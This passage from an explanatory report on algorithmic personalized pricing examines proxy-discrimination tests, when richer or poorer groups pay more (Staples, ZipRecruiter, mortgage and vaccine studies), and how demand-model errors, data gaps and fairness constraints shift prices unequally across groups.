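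Other definitions depend on whether a covariate has any predictive value beyond what it reveals about the group. This test is more relevant, but many covariates both reveal group membership and add predictive value of their own. Gillis points out that even the zip code, the standard example of a proxy for race, probably helps predict default in its own right, since house prices rise and fall differently in different areas. Judging by intuition which covariates are logically connected to the outcome works poorly when there are dozens of them.

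Inspecting the list of a model's covariates doesn't help much either. Gillis and Spiess fitted a lasso, a method that sets many effects to exactly zero, to ten samples from the same population. The same set of more than 80 yes-or-no variables was available each time, but the variables it selected changed considerably from sample to sample. The predictions for each racial group still looked much the same in the samples they compared. When many covariates carry overlapping information, chance can determine which ones end up in the model. A regulator might therefore find the zip code in one seller's model and not in another's, even though both produce the same price gap.

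### Estimating with the group and pricing without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method for eliminating proxy effects that retains more predictive accuracy than banning the disputed variables. The company first fits its model with the protected attribute included, which estimates the group's effect directly and keeps the other coefficients from absorbing it. When the company then makes predictions, it sets the protected attribute to the population average for everyone.

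In the example where only the group matters, location would have no effect in the fitted model. The seller would then use the overall mix of customers, 55% A and 45% B, in both zip codes and charge everyone $77. The price gap would disappear, and the seller would lose the roughly $1,300 it had gained from using zip codes. In the example where only location matters, the group has no effect to remove, so prices would stay at $100 and $60 and the gap at $20. This method distinguishes between the two cases, unlike the tests based on correlation.

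Pope and Sydnor's method improves on a ban when a covariate both affects the best price in its own right and stands in for group membership. Suppose living in zip 1 raises the best price by $10 in its own right and by another $20 because more of its residents belong to group A. Banning the zip code removes the whole $30 difference, while Pope and Sydnor's method removes the $20 and keeps the $10.

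The method has several weaknesses. The seller needs to know the group of every customer in the data it uses to fit the model, and most retailers don't record their customers' race. Using the attribute may create legal problems, even if the seller uses it only to estimate the model. The method also can't separate the two effects if the groups hardly overlap. If everyone in zip 1 belonged to group A and everyone in zip 2 to group B, no amount of data could show whether location or group membership explained the difference in demand. The method is simplest when group membership shifts demand by the same amount for everyone. If a covariate has different effects in different groups, the seller also has to decide how to average those effects.

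Most importantly, the method removes only the part of the price gap that comes from proxies. It leaves the $20 gap in the example where only location matters, so it will not satisfy someone who objects to that gap.

### The Input Accountability Test

*Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, by Bartlett and colleagues, found that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers higher mortgage rates. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, also by Bartlett and colleagues, proposes a different rule for which inputs companies may use. Its Input Accountability Test takes its logic from US employment law, and companies would apply it to each input separately. As Gillis describes it, the company splits an input into the part that relates to a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and the remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected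 attribute, the company may not use the input.

The rule is appealing because it allows an input that affects one group more than another if the legitimate target explains the difference. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which inputs sound relevant, and a company can apply it before using a model.

But almost any input that correlates with race will fail this test, because no input matches the target perfectly. In the example where only location matters, the zip code determines how demand varies between customers, and group membership is irrelevant. Yet residents of the same zip code differ widely in what they will pay, so the zip code explains only about 15% of the variation in willingness to pay. After a seller removes the part of the zip code that relates to willingness to pay, about 85% of its covariance with group membership remains, so the zip code fails. It also fails in the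 example where only the group matters, because the remaining share is nearly the same. Gillis makes a similar objection for credit, arguing that even traditional inputs would be unlikely to pass and that lenders might be unable to personalize loans at all.

Retail pricing adds two difficulties. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but a seller never observes what a customer would have paid, so it would have to run the test on estimates of willingness to pay. Someone also has to decide whether willingness to pay is a legitimate target. If only cost differences can justify different prices, no input in either example has a legitimate part, because every customer costs the same to serve, and any input that correlates with the group would fail the test.

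An earlier version of Bartlett and colleagues' approach allowed inputs only to the extent that they fit an economic model of how people repay debts, with variables such as income, wealth and living expenses. Gillis objects that such models are incomplete. Research on small loans in developing countries, for example, suggests that people default less when they repay in public, which the model leaves out. Lenders also rarely observe wealth directly, so they would have to infer it from other data and again decide which data are proxies.

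A variable can be partly a proxy and partly an ordinary predictor, so some legal scholars treat proxy discrimination as a matter of degree. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers cap how strongly a variable may act as a proxy, and refine the caps as courts and developers learn more. A cap would avoid the choice between banning a variable and allowing it without limit, but regulators would still need a way to measure proxy power that accounts for combinations of variables.

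### Testing the prices themselves

Gillis and Spiess propose that regulators examine a pricing model's results rather than its inputs. Their "discrimination stress test" is modeled on regulators' tests of how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis. Before a lender applied a pricing rule to real customers, a regulator would run the rule on a sample of people whose race the regulator knows. The lender would not need to collect data on race. Gillis and Spiess advise regulators to keep the sample secret so that lenders can't design rules that do well only on those people.

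Such a test would work equally well for a retailer's prices, and it would detect gaps that come from many weak clues. But it would measure the whole gap without showing how much of it came from proxies. To find that out, the regulator would also need sales data by group, to check whether customers with the same covariates but from different groups buy at different rates.

The result also depends on the sample. Gillis and Spiess applied the same rule to applicants in Suffolk County, which includes some of the more urban parts of the Boston area, and to applicants in more rural parts. The racial groups' predicted risks were quite different in Suffolk County but very similar in the rural parts. A regulator that tested the rule only on the rural sample would have missed most of the gap.

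## Why the higher price falls sometimes on richer groups and sometimes on poorer ones

A customer may accept a high price because they have plenty of money or because they lack alternatives. The first reason tends to raise prices for richer groups, while the second often raises them for poorer ones. Which group faces the higher average price depends on which reason the seller's covariates reflect.

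Income affects willingness to pay because spending $100 means giving up less for someone who earns $10,000 a month than for someone who earns $2,000. Kallus and Zhou assume that the groups willing to pay the most are usually those with more money. This makes them slightly optimistic, since a seller has a reason to charge low-income customers less if those customers are more sensitive to price.

Tastes can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to income. A New York City study that Kallus and Zhou cite found that women paid 7% more than men on average, including for pink razors that were otherwise the same as men's. Women earn less than men on average, so income can't explain this. Each razor had the same price for everyone, but a seller that knew which customers preferred pink could produce the same gap with targeted discounts.

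Nobody will knowingly pay a seller more than it would cost to get the same product elsewhere, but customers have to know about the alternative, and finding it takes time. Highly paid people lose more income by spending an hour comparing prices, while someone with two jobs and no car may not have an hour to spare. The need to search can therefore raise the price that both richer and poorer customers are willing to pay.

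Customers also make mistakes about the product. Someone who overestimates how often they will go to the gym will pay more for a membership than it is worth to them.

The most profitable price for a group depends on the spread of its members' willingness to pay as well as the average. Suppose an extra sale costs the seller nothing. If everyone in one group will pay up to $100, the most profitable price for that group is $100. In another group, three-quarters will pay up to $90 and the rest up to $200, which averages $117.50. The most profitable price for this group is only $90, because everyone would buy at that price, while a price of $200 would bring in an average of $50 per group member.

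### A rival that only some customers can reach

Suppose an item is worth v to a buyer, a rival sells the same item for r, and getting to the rival costs the buyer t in time and fares. Then

willingness to pay = the smaller of v and r + t

Suppose a seller's rival charges $80 for the same item. A rich buyer values the item at $150 and can get to the rival for $5, so this buyer will pay the seller at most $85. A poorer buyer values the item at $110 and would spend $40 getting to the rival. Buying there would cost $120 in total, which is more than the item is worth to this buyer, so they will pay the seller up to $110. The most the poorer buyer will pay is therefore $25 higher, even though they value the item $40 less than the rich buyer does.

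If the rival closed, the rich buyer would pay up to $150, and the poorer buyer would still pay up to $110. If getting to the rival cost each of them $5, both would pay at most $85.

The same reversal can happen to whole groups. Suppose there are 1,000 rich and 1,000 poor customers with these valuations. Eighty percent of the rich customers live in zip 1, where getting to the rival costs $5, and 80% of the poor customers live in zip 2, where it costs $40. The seller sets one price for each zip code, and extra sales cost it nothing.

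| | Price in zip 1 | Price in zip 2 | Rich group's average | Poor group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rival | $150 | $110 | $142 | $118 |
| With the rival | $85 | $110 | $90 | $105 |

Without the rival, the seller earns the most in zip 1 by charging $150 and selling only to the 800 rich customers. With the rival, nobody in zip 1 will pay more than $85, so the price there falls by $65. The price in zip 2 stays at $110 because, although the 200 rich customers there would now pay up to $120, the seller earns more by selling to everyone at $110. The rich group's average price is therefore $24 higher than the poor group's without the rival, but $15 lower with it.

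The customers' incomes are the same in both rows, so knowing that zip 1 is richer is not enough to predict which group pays more. The poor group would not benefit if the seller used income data instead of zip codes. With the rival present, a seller that knew only customers' incomes would charge the poor $110 and the rich $85, widening the gap from $15 to $25, because poorer customers are more likely to live far from the rival.

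The gap is also a poor measure of whether a group is better off. Once there is a rival, the poor group pays more on average than the rich group, but its average price is $13 lower than it was without the rival.

In 2012, the Wall Street Journal found that the office-supply chain Staples varied its online prices by location. The newspaper simulated visits to the company's website from more than 42,000 US zip codes, and the prices of several products differed by about 8% on average, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. VentureBeat reported that customers within 20 miles of a rival store, such as OfficeMax or Office Depot, got discounts. Distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pattern, according to Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce*.

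RetailWire's *Variable Online Pricing Gaining More Attention* reported that Staples said its prices varied with several factors, including the "costs of doing business". Cost differences could explain the pattern only if they closely followed the distance to competitors' stores, which seems unlikely.

Kallus and Zhou describe the result of Staples' pricing as higher prices for rural areas. Rural customers are not necessarily poor, and a wealthy rural family would also have paid more. The Staples case is therefore better evidence that retailers price by customers' alternatives than that this practice makes poor people pay more. Such pricing would produce a price gap between income groups wherever chains avoid opening stores in poor areas.

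### Lower prices for customers who will pay less

A seller that charges everyone the same price often sets it too high for some customers. Personalization lets the seller offer those customers a lower price without cutting it for everyone else. If those customers are the poorer ones, personalized pricing helps them.

The ZipRecruiter study provides the best measurements of this effect, although its customers were employers. Dubé and Misra calculated that 63% of employers would have paid less under personalized pricing than at the most profitable single price, $327. These employers tended to be smaller. The typical company with a low personalized price had 10 employees, compared with 20 for one with a high price. Companies that offered their staff more benefits also tended to have higher personalized prices.

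Dubé and Misra tested the prices on about 5,300 new small employers in October and November 2015. ZipRecruiter randomly assigned each employer to the old price of $99, a price of $249, or a personalized price of at most $499. About 15% subscribed in each of the last two groups, but the personalized prices brought in $41.59 per employer, 10% more than the $37.79 from the $249 price. The difference was close to what the model had predicted, though it could still be due to chance. Dubé and Misra estimated an 87% probability that personalized pricing was more profitable than the $249 price.

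Customers as a whole would still have lost. Compared with the single price of $327, personalized pricing without the $499 cap would have reduced total consumer surplus (the most customers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) by 25%, because a minority of employers would have lost more than the majority gained. Dubé and Misra also calculated averages that give extra weight to the customers who benefit least from the service. One rose by 1% under personalized pricing, and another, which gives those customers even more weight, rose by 39%. Whether personalization helped customers overall therefore depends partly on how much weight those who benefit least are given.

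Whether a customer loses from personalized pricing also depends on the price used for comparison. ZipRecruiter's old price was $99, and it never charged everyone $327. Every personalized price in the main calculation was above $99, so every customer would have lost compared with the old price. The loss of surplus was 47%, according to the abstract of Dubé and Misra's working paper. More than half of employers would also have paid more under personalized pricing than the $249 the company later chose as its standard price. Even with personalized prices capped at $499, total consumer surplus was 11% lower than it would have been at $249.

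Dubé and Misra defend the comparison with $327 by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned about its demand and raised its price anyway. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of personalization. But a company that starts experimenting with prices may discover at the same time that it can charge everyone more and charge some customers more than others, so its customers will experience both changes together.

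CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says the study shows that more than 60% of "individual consumers" pay less, mainly those with tighter budgets or less urgent needs. But a company with 10 employees may have a low willingness to pay because it rarely hires or can recruit through friends, and neither reason makes it comparable to a poor household. The study shows that personalization can lower prices for most customers of a seller with a lot of market power, but it can't show that the customers who pay less in a shop selling to the public would be the poor ones.

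Kallus and Zhou address income directly in their vaccine study, which uses a Swedish survey of whether people would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. They fitted a demand model to the answers, using covariates such as income, age, local risk and knowledge of the disease. They then compared three ways of setting the price to maximize revenue.

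| Pricing | Low-income people who would buy | Reported revenue (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 24.2% | 313.6 |
| One price for each income group | 26.7% | 282.2 |
| Personalized prices | 27.5% | 318.8 |

Personalized prices increased take-up among low-income people by 3.3 percentage points and revenue by 1.7%. Prices were generally lower for the low-income group than for the high-income one. Kallus and Zhou also found that revenue from the low-income group changed little at prices near the most profitable one. A health service could therefore charge this group less and vaccinate many more of its members while losing little revenue.

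But the reported revenue of 282.2 for group-based pricing can't be right if all three rows use the same model and the same people. A seller that can set two prices could set both equal to the best single price and earn 313.6, so its best pair of prices must earn at least that much. Kallus and Zhou conclude from the lower figure that a seller would have no incentive to price by income group, which doesn't follow. The inconsistency is also a reason to treat the other figures with some caution.

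The data come from a survey, and people may not do what they say they would. The survey also asked about a single vaccine at a single price, so differences in how easily people could get it elsewhere had little chance to affect their answers. Income therefore probably mattered more, relative to the availability of alternatives, than it would in a market with several sellers.

Kallus and Zhou's microcredit study uses data from a lender of small loans that had offered its past borrowers randomly chosen interest rates. From the borrowers' actual decisions, Kallus and Zhou designed a formula for personalized rates and estimated that it would bring in more revenue than the best single rate. They also estimated that more women and more low-income people would borrow, while fewer better-off people would, because their rates would rise. The lender never used these rates, so these results are predictions.

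The formula could use demographic data as well as income, location and loan history, so a group-blind formula might not produce the same pattern. Easier access to a vaccine is also a clearer benefit to poor people than easier access to loans, because more borrowing isn't necessarily good for the borrower.

### Borrowers with little cash or few other offers

Kallus and Zhou point out that in lending, people with low incomes can have a high willingness to pay. A lender may find that it can raise interest rates for subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records, without losing their business, because they have trouble getting credit elsewhere.

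It is usually hard to show that lenders earn a higher profit margin on subprime borrowers, because these borrowers also default more often and a higher rate may only cover that risk. It is easier with many US mortgages, because the lender bears little or none of the default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many of these loans, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If two borrowers with such loans pose the same risk but pay different rates, most of the difference should be the lender's margin.

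*Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, by Bartlett and colleagues, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, both on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee and on FHA loans. The gaps were larger in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The higher rates cost Black and Latino borrowers more than $450 million a year. The gaps persisted at financial-technology lenders, which rely more on automated decisions. They were similar to those at other lenders for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller for some FHA loans.

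Lenders may have charged more where borrowers had fewer offers or compared them less. The gap was concentrated in minority neighborhoods, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) responded to an earlier version of the study by arguing that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "discount points" up front to lower their rate, with each point costing 1% of the loan, or accept a higher rate in exchange for cash from the lender toward their closing costs. Someone who pays a higher rate may therefore have paid less at the start.

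Bhutta and Hizmo compared rates, points and fees on FHA-insured loans from 2014 and 2015 among borrowers with similar credit scores who used the same lender in the same area and week. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 to 3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), but they also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. Lenders offered every group nearly the same trade-off between points and rates.

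Lenders earned about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers than from white ones. Lenders made more profit on loans with high rates and low upfront costs, and Black borrowers chose these loans more often. Bhutta and Hizmo think the most likely reason is that Black borrowers had less cash or different preferences, though they can't rule out that lenders steered them toward these loans.

If this explanation is right, the gap arises much as it did in the earlier example where only location mattered. Everyone faces the same terms, but one group is more often in a position where those terms cost more. Unlike in that example, mortgage borrowers choose from a menu of loans, so this is second-degree price discrimination. The lender doesn't need to predict who is short of cash, because those borrowers pick the more profitable loan themselves.

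*Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, presents evidence that groups get different menus of rates and points. It examines conforming mortgages, the type that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, from 2018 and 2019. Comparing rates among borrowers who paid the same points can mislead if groups prefer different combinations, so the researchers estimated how much one group would pay to swap its menu for another's. On average, Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 2.0 basis points higher to get white borrowers' menus, and Hispanic borrowers would have accepted 1.5 basis points more. On a $200,000 loan, 2 basis points come to about $40 a year.

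These differences appeared mainly among borrowers who had higher credit scores and borrowed less relative to the value of their homes, so default risk and a shortage of willing lenders probably don't explain them. These borrowers may have compared fewer offers, or lenders may have treated them differently because of their race. Bhutta and Hizmo studied other loans in other years, so the two studies may both be right about the loans they cover.

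The mortgage studies provide good evidence that lenders' margins can differ between racial groups even when the lenders' risk is the same. They are weaker evidence about personalized pricing, because none of them observed how lenders set their rates.

### Customers who misjudge the product

The legal scholar Bar-Gill divides willingness to pay into a part that comes from customers' preferences and a part that comes from their misperceptions. When customers overestimate a product's value, a seller can charge them more than it is worth to them. Suppose two customers would each get $60 worth of use from a subscription. One knows this, while the other expects to use it more and would pay $100. A seller that charges each customer the most they will pay leaves the first with no net gain and the second with a $40 loss. If the subscription costs $70 to supply, the seller can profit only from the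 mistaken customer, and that sale wastes $10 because supplying the subscription costs $10 more than it is worth to the customer.

In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says that fine-tuning prices is not necessarily bad, but that it does much more harm when people pay more because of a bias than when they pay more because they are richer or like the product more. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) argues that individualized prices can increase efficiency and might even promote fair distribution, but that the harm from exploiting buyers' ignorance or biases can fall disproportionately on some groups, including women and people of color. *Algorithmic Harm*, by Bar-Gill and Sunstein, gives unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term as examples of biases that can make algorithms harmful.

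A seller can do this unintentionally. Its sales data show that certain customers keep buying at high prices, but not why. A demand model fitted to those data will yield higher recommended prices for them whether they value the product highly or misunderstand it.

This argument alone doesn't predict whether rich or poor groups will pay more. People who can't afford advice may misjudge a complicated loan, and wealthy people can misjudge an investment fund. Mistakes can also make people willing to pay less. Kallus and Zhou suggest that poor households may undervalue preventive healthcare because they have too much else to deal with, although they may also lack the money. A seller that responds with a lower price would help them, because they would get a vaccine or a mosquito net worth more to them than they realize. Pricing based on people's mistakes therefore does the most harm when they overvalue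 a product, and it harms poorer groups in particular if they are the ones who overvalue it.

### When to expect each direction

Richer groups are likely to face higher prices when customers in every group understand the product and have similar alternatives to it, or none, because differences in income then have the most influence on what people will pay. The vaccine survey comes close to these conditions. ZipRecruiter probably had few close rivals too, since its sales fell slowly as its price rose.

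Poorer groups are likely to face higher prices when cheaper options exist but are harder for them to use. The obstacle may be distance, as with Staples, or a lack of cash up front, as Bhutta and Hizmo suspect for mortgages. Urgent need has a similar effect because it leaves no time to shop around. Covariates such as the distance to a competitor or a habit of buying without comparing prices will reflect these differences, even if the seller doesn't know anyone's income.

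Adding competitors doesn't necessarily help everyone equally. CCIA cites theoretical work in which rivals use data to identify one another's customers and offer them discounts, which lowers average prices. In the two-zip example, customers in zip 1 benefit this way, but the rival is too far from zip 2 to lower the price there. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a ride-hailing study that also points to competition. Market power, more than the use of customer data, explained most of the loss to riders and drivers under the alternative pricing systems the study examined.

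Price gaps by race and by income can go in opposite directions because the data a seller uses to set prices may reflect both customers' incomes and their alternatives. Suppose a seller charges $60, plus $20 for customers with high incomes and $30 for customers who live far from a rival. Racial groups A and B are the same size, and within each group, distance is unrelated to income.

| | High income | Far from a rival | Average price |
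|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 20% | $80 |
| Group B | 30% | 60% | $84 |

High-income customers pay $89.60 on average, about $15 more than the $74.40 that low-income customers pay. Yet group B, the poorer of the two racial groups, pays $4 more than group A. Its members more often live far from a rival seller, which raises their prices by more than their lower incomes reduce them. This pattern is plausible because segregation can leave people of different races with different local shops even when their incomes are equal.

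Someone who checked these prices only by income would see that they favor the poor but miss the racial gap. A racial gap also doesn't show which income group pays more. Asians more often lived where the Princeton Review charged more, but its richer customers could have paid either more or less than its poorer ones. Removing income from the formula could also widen the racial gap. If the seller in this example dropped the $20 charge for high incomes and changed nothing else, the gap would grow from $4 to $12.

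## How errors in the demand model fall unequally on groups

The examples so far assumed that a seller knows exactly how demand falls as the price rises. But sellers have to estimate this, and their estimates may be more accurate for some groups than for others. Where the estimates are wrong, customers face prices that don't even maximize the seller's profit.

Suppose all of group A lives in zip 1 and all of group B in zip 2, and their cut-off prices are $200 and $120. As before, demand falls in a straight line and an extra sale costs nothing, so the most profitable prices are $100 and $60. The seller could charge these prices using zip codes alone.

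But suppose the seller's demand model underestimates group B's price sensitivity. Each extra dollar actually loses the seller 1/120 of group B, compared with 1/200 of group A. The model's estimate for group B is 1/150, halfway between the two. The seller therefore acts as if group B's cut-off price were $150, and charges $75.

| Group B | At $60 | At $75 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who buy | 50% | 37.5% | −25% |
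| Revenue per customer | $30.00 | $28.13 | −6% |
| Consumer surplus per customer | $15.00 | $8.44 | −44% |

The table averages consumer surplus, or what buyers gain from their purchases, over everyone in the group. At $60, half the group buys, and buyers gain an average of $30 each. At $75, fewer people buy and each gains less.

The seller loses little by overcharging because the higher price from the remaining buyers almost makes up for the lost sales. With straight-line demand, a price 10% too high reduces the seller's revenue from the group by only 1% but reduces buyers' surplus by 19%. The seller therefore has little reason to notice the error or to pay for better data. Charging $15 too little would also reduce its revenue by 6%, but would raise buyers' surplus by 56%.

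The error also narrows the price gap from $40 to $25. An auditor who looked only at average prices might count this as progress, even though group A pays the same as before and group B is worse off.

### Few customers and few price changes

The simplest cause of such errors is too few observations. Suppose a seller knows that everyone in group B would take the product for free, and offers it to 100 of them at $60. On average 50 will buy, but chance typically shifts the number by about five. If 55 buy, the seller will estimate a cut-off price of $133 and charge $67. If 45 buy, it will charge $55. With 2,500 customers, the price would typically be within about $1 of $60.

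Chance is as likely to lower a small group's price as to raise it. To reduce this noise, however, many models pull the estimates for small groups toward those for everyone else, which causes errors in a predictable direction. A simple version uses a weighted average:

estimated sensitivity = [n/(n + k)] × the group's own figure + [k/(n + k)] × the majority's figure

Here n is the number of customers in the group and k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 500, the estimate for a group of 500 customers ends up halfway to the majority's, which gives group B its $75 price. With 4,500 customers, group B's price would be $62.50. The lasso that Dubé and Misra used can remove the difference between groups entirely. Group B's price would then be $100, and only one in six of its customers would buy.

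Pulling the estimates closer together often improves a model's predictions overall. But it leads the seller to overcharge small groups that are more sensitive to price than the majority, and to undercharge those that are less sensitive. If the members of a small group have few other places to shop, the error may lower the prices they pay.

To estimate price sensitivity well, a seller also needs its past prices to have varied enough. If it has tried only $59 and $61, it needs about 100 times as many customers to get an estimate as precise as it could with $50 and $70. A chain that often changes its city prices but rarely its small-town prices would therefore know much less about demand in small towns.

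### Worse data on poorer and minority customers

Data brokers, which collect and resell information about people, know less about some groups than others. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker’s Coverage*, bought the ages of 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina from the broker Experian and checked them against voter records. Experian had the right age, to within a year, for 64% of white voters, 59% of Black voters, 55% of Asian voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. The figure was 67% for white voters in the zip codes with the least poverty and 45% for Hispanic voters in those with the most. Racial differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex and local poverty. They tested only one broker and one piece of information, age.

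A broader study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in five field tests covering 15 brokers. The brokers were more likely to have profiles of people with high incomes or in affluent areas, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between the brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Neumann and colleagues link accuracy to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own, and call the resulting lack of accurate data about people with lower incomes a "data desert".

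Better statistical methods may not fix these unequal errors. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit records of 50 million Americans to study how well a common credit score predicts default. Its accuracy, measured by the AUC, was 7–9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Fitting a separate model to each group barely narrowed the difference. Much of it came from thin credit files, which cover few loans or few years. The problem can perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders reject build less credit history for the next lender to use.

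These studies provide good evidence that companies have worse data on some groups, but none measured the effect on retail prices. A seller that knows little about a customer will probably charge close to its average price. That hurts a poor customer who would have received a discount, but it helps one whose data would have revealed a lack of alternatives.

### Deleted and hidden data

Privacy measures can also cause errors. *Data Privacy in Pricing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses mathematical models to study what happens when sellers delete old customer data or some customers hide theirs.

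Deleting a variable that the seller used to set past prices can bias the estimated effect of price, which is another form of the omitted-variable problem. Suppose the seller has been charging the correct prices, $100 in zip 1 and $60 in zip 2, and half of each group bought. If it deletes the zip codes from its sales records, the remaining data show that half of the customers offered each price bought, as if price made no difference. A model fitted to these data would yield far higher prices. If the seller had assigned prices at random, deleting the zip codes would not have biased the estimated effect of price.

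Chen and colleagues find that the resulting change in prices is larger when past prices were more strongly personalized. Whether prices rise or fall depends on the product, for example on whether people buy more or less of it as their incomes rise. When only some customers hide their data, prices move in opposite directions for those who do and those who don't, which could harm low-income customers who guard their privacy. A seller can try to correct for the bias, but this may increase the risk of setting a price that is far off.

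Other ways of protecting privacy may do less damage. *Privacy preserving personalized revenue management* (2024) studies differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a system's output. It finds that this protection reduces revenue only slightly compared with ordinary estimation error, provided that the seller has enough data. The finding comes from proofs and synthetic data and concerns the seller's total revenue, so it doesn't guarantee accurate prices for a small group.

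### Errors in the level and slope of demand

A model can be wrong about how many customers will buy at a given price, which is the level of demand, or about how many will leave if the price rises, which is the slope. Kallus and Zhou split the error in the price into these two parts. For straight-line demand, and with a minus sign restored that their proof loses, the result is

p̂ − p\* = [(D̂(p̂) − D(p̂)) + p̂ × (s − ŝ)] / 2s

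Here p̂ is the price the seller charges and p\* is the most profitable price. D̂(p̂) is the share of customers the model predicts will buy at p̂, and D(p̂) is the share who do. The true share of customers lost per extra dollar is s, and the model's estimate of it is ŝ. The price is too high if the model predicts too many sales or underestimates how many customers a price increase would drive away.

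In the example, the model predicts that 50% of group B will buy at $75, but only 37.5% do, so the level error is 0.125. The slope error is 1/120 − 1/150, or 1/600, and multiplying it by $75 gives another 0.125. Dividing the total of 0.25 by 2/120 gives the $15 overcharge, and each error accounts for half of it.

The two errors can also cancel out, so a model can predict demand inaccurately and still produce an accurate price. The table shows three wrong models of group B's demand, which is really 1 − p/120.

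| Model of demand | Price charged | Predicted share who buy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p/150 | $75 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.75 − p/200 | $75 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 − p/150 | $60 | 40% | 50% |

The second model predicts sales perfectly at the price the seller charges, but that price is $15 too high. The third predicts sales badly but leads to the right price. A seller could therefore predict sales equally well for two groups and still overcharge one of them. Testing the models at several prices would reveal the error in the second one, which predicts that 25% of group B would buy at $100 when only 17% would.

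### Retraining on the seller's own sales

Sellers often update their models with new sales data, but this doesn't necessarily correct the price. A seller that used the second model would charge $75, see exactly the sales it expected and have no reason to change anything.

Suppose the seller first assumes that group B's demand matches that of group A, the majority, and charges $100. Sales are much lower than predicted. The seller concludes that the product appeals less to group B, but doesn't change its estimate of the group's price sensitivity. If it corrects only the estimated level of demand after each round of sales, its price goes from $100 to $67, $78 and $74, then settles at $75.

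This seller is careless, because its early price changes contained the information it needed. But even a careful seller may fail to learn the true slope. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) describe a known problem in which a seller stops learning because it keeps re-estimating demand and charging whatever price then looks best. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove a more general result in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. They consider a decision-maker that correctly assumes demand is a straight line, updates its beliefs rationally and lets its price respond smoothly to them. Under mild conditions, the decision-maker's estimate of the slope almost always settles on a wrong value.

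A new sale provides information about the slope of demand in proportion to the squared distance between its price and the average past price. As the seller becomes surer of its estimates, it changes its price less, and new sales then provide too little information to finish correcting its estimate of the slope.

In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), Kaji and colleagues prove that deliberately trying other prices to learn about demand doesn't solve the problem for a seller that values future profits even slightly less than current ones. At some point, more experiments cost the seller more than they are worth.

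These proofs don't establish how large the error will usually be, and it could be tiny. The researchers also show, however, that a seller that starts fairly confident in certain wrong beliefs will probably stay close to them. They simulated sellers over 1,000 periods in a market where the true slope was −1. Sellers that started with an estimate of −0.5 ended at a median of −0.66, and those that started at −1.5 ended at −1.57. Once prices had settled, these estimates would correspond to prices about 20% too high and 22% too low. But the simulated sellers valued the next period's profit at only 60% of the current period's, which is very impatient for a company that changes its prices every week.

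Starting beliefs can affect groups unequally because a seller with little data on a small group may begin by assuming it has the majority's price sensitivity. Kaji and colleagues find that even decision-makers with the same model and starting beliefs can end up with opposite errors, depending on the results they happen to see. Two neighborhoods with identical demand could therefore end up with different prices. If different groups live in them, the groups will face different prices even though they are equally willing to pay.

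Sellers can avoid this problem if something keeps their prices changing. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) cites earlier work showing that sellers with limited stock do learn, because the best price changes as the stock runs down. Competitors' actions or outside data could also help. Keskin and Zeevi show that modified versions of the simple strategy perform about as well as possible in the long run, and ZipRecruiter avoided the problem by testing ten prices at random. But a seller gains less from such tests in a small group, because a better price would affect fewer sales.

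The evidence that retraining can leave a price wrong indefinitely comes entirely from proofs and simulations. It does not show how often this happens to real retailers or which groups it affects.

### Making the model equally accurate for each group

A common fairness rule in machine learning requires a model to have the same average prediction error for every group. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) show that this rule can make prices better or worse for customers. They study a seller with two groups, straight-line demand and unlimited data. One group's purchases are inherently harder to predict, so the seller can equalize the errors only by making its model less accurate for the other group.

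The seller can satisfy the fairness rule by estimating the easier-to-predict group's price sensitivity as either too low or too high. Both mistakes increase the prediction error by the same amount, so the rule doesn't favor either. Suppose group B is easier to predict, and the seller has to misestimate its sensitivity by 20% to satisfy the rule.

| Estimate of group B's sensitivity | Price | Seller's revenue from group B | Group B's surplus |
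|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | $75 | −6% | −44% |
| Correct | $60 | – | – |
| 20% too high | $50 | −3% | +36% |

Standard optimization software usually returns only one of the two solutions, depending on its internal settings. If each is equally likely, group B's expected surplus falls by about 4%. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that expected consumer surplus also falls in their model, at least until the seller has moved a certain distance toward equal errors. If one group is much harder to predict than the other, only the solution with lower prices remains, because the other would require demand to rise with price.

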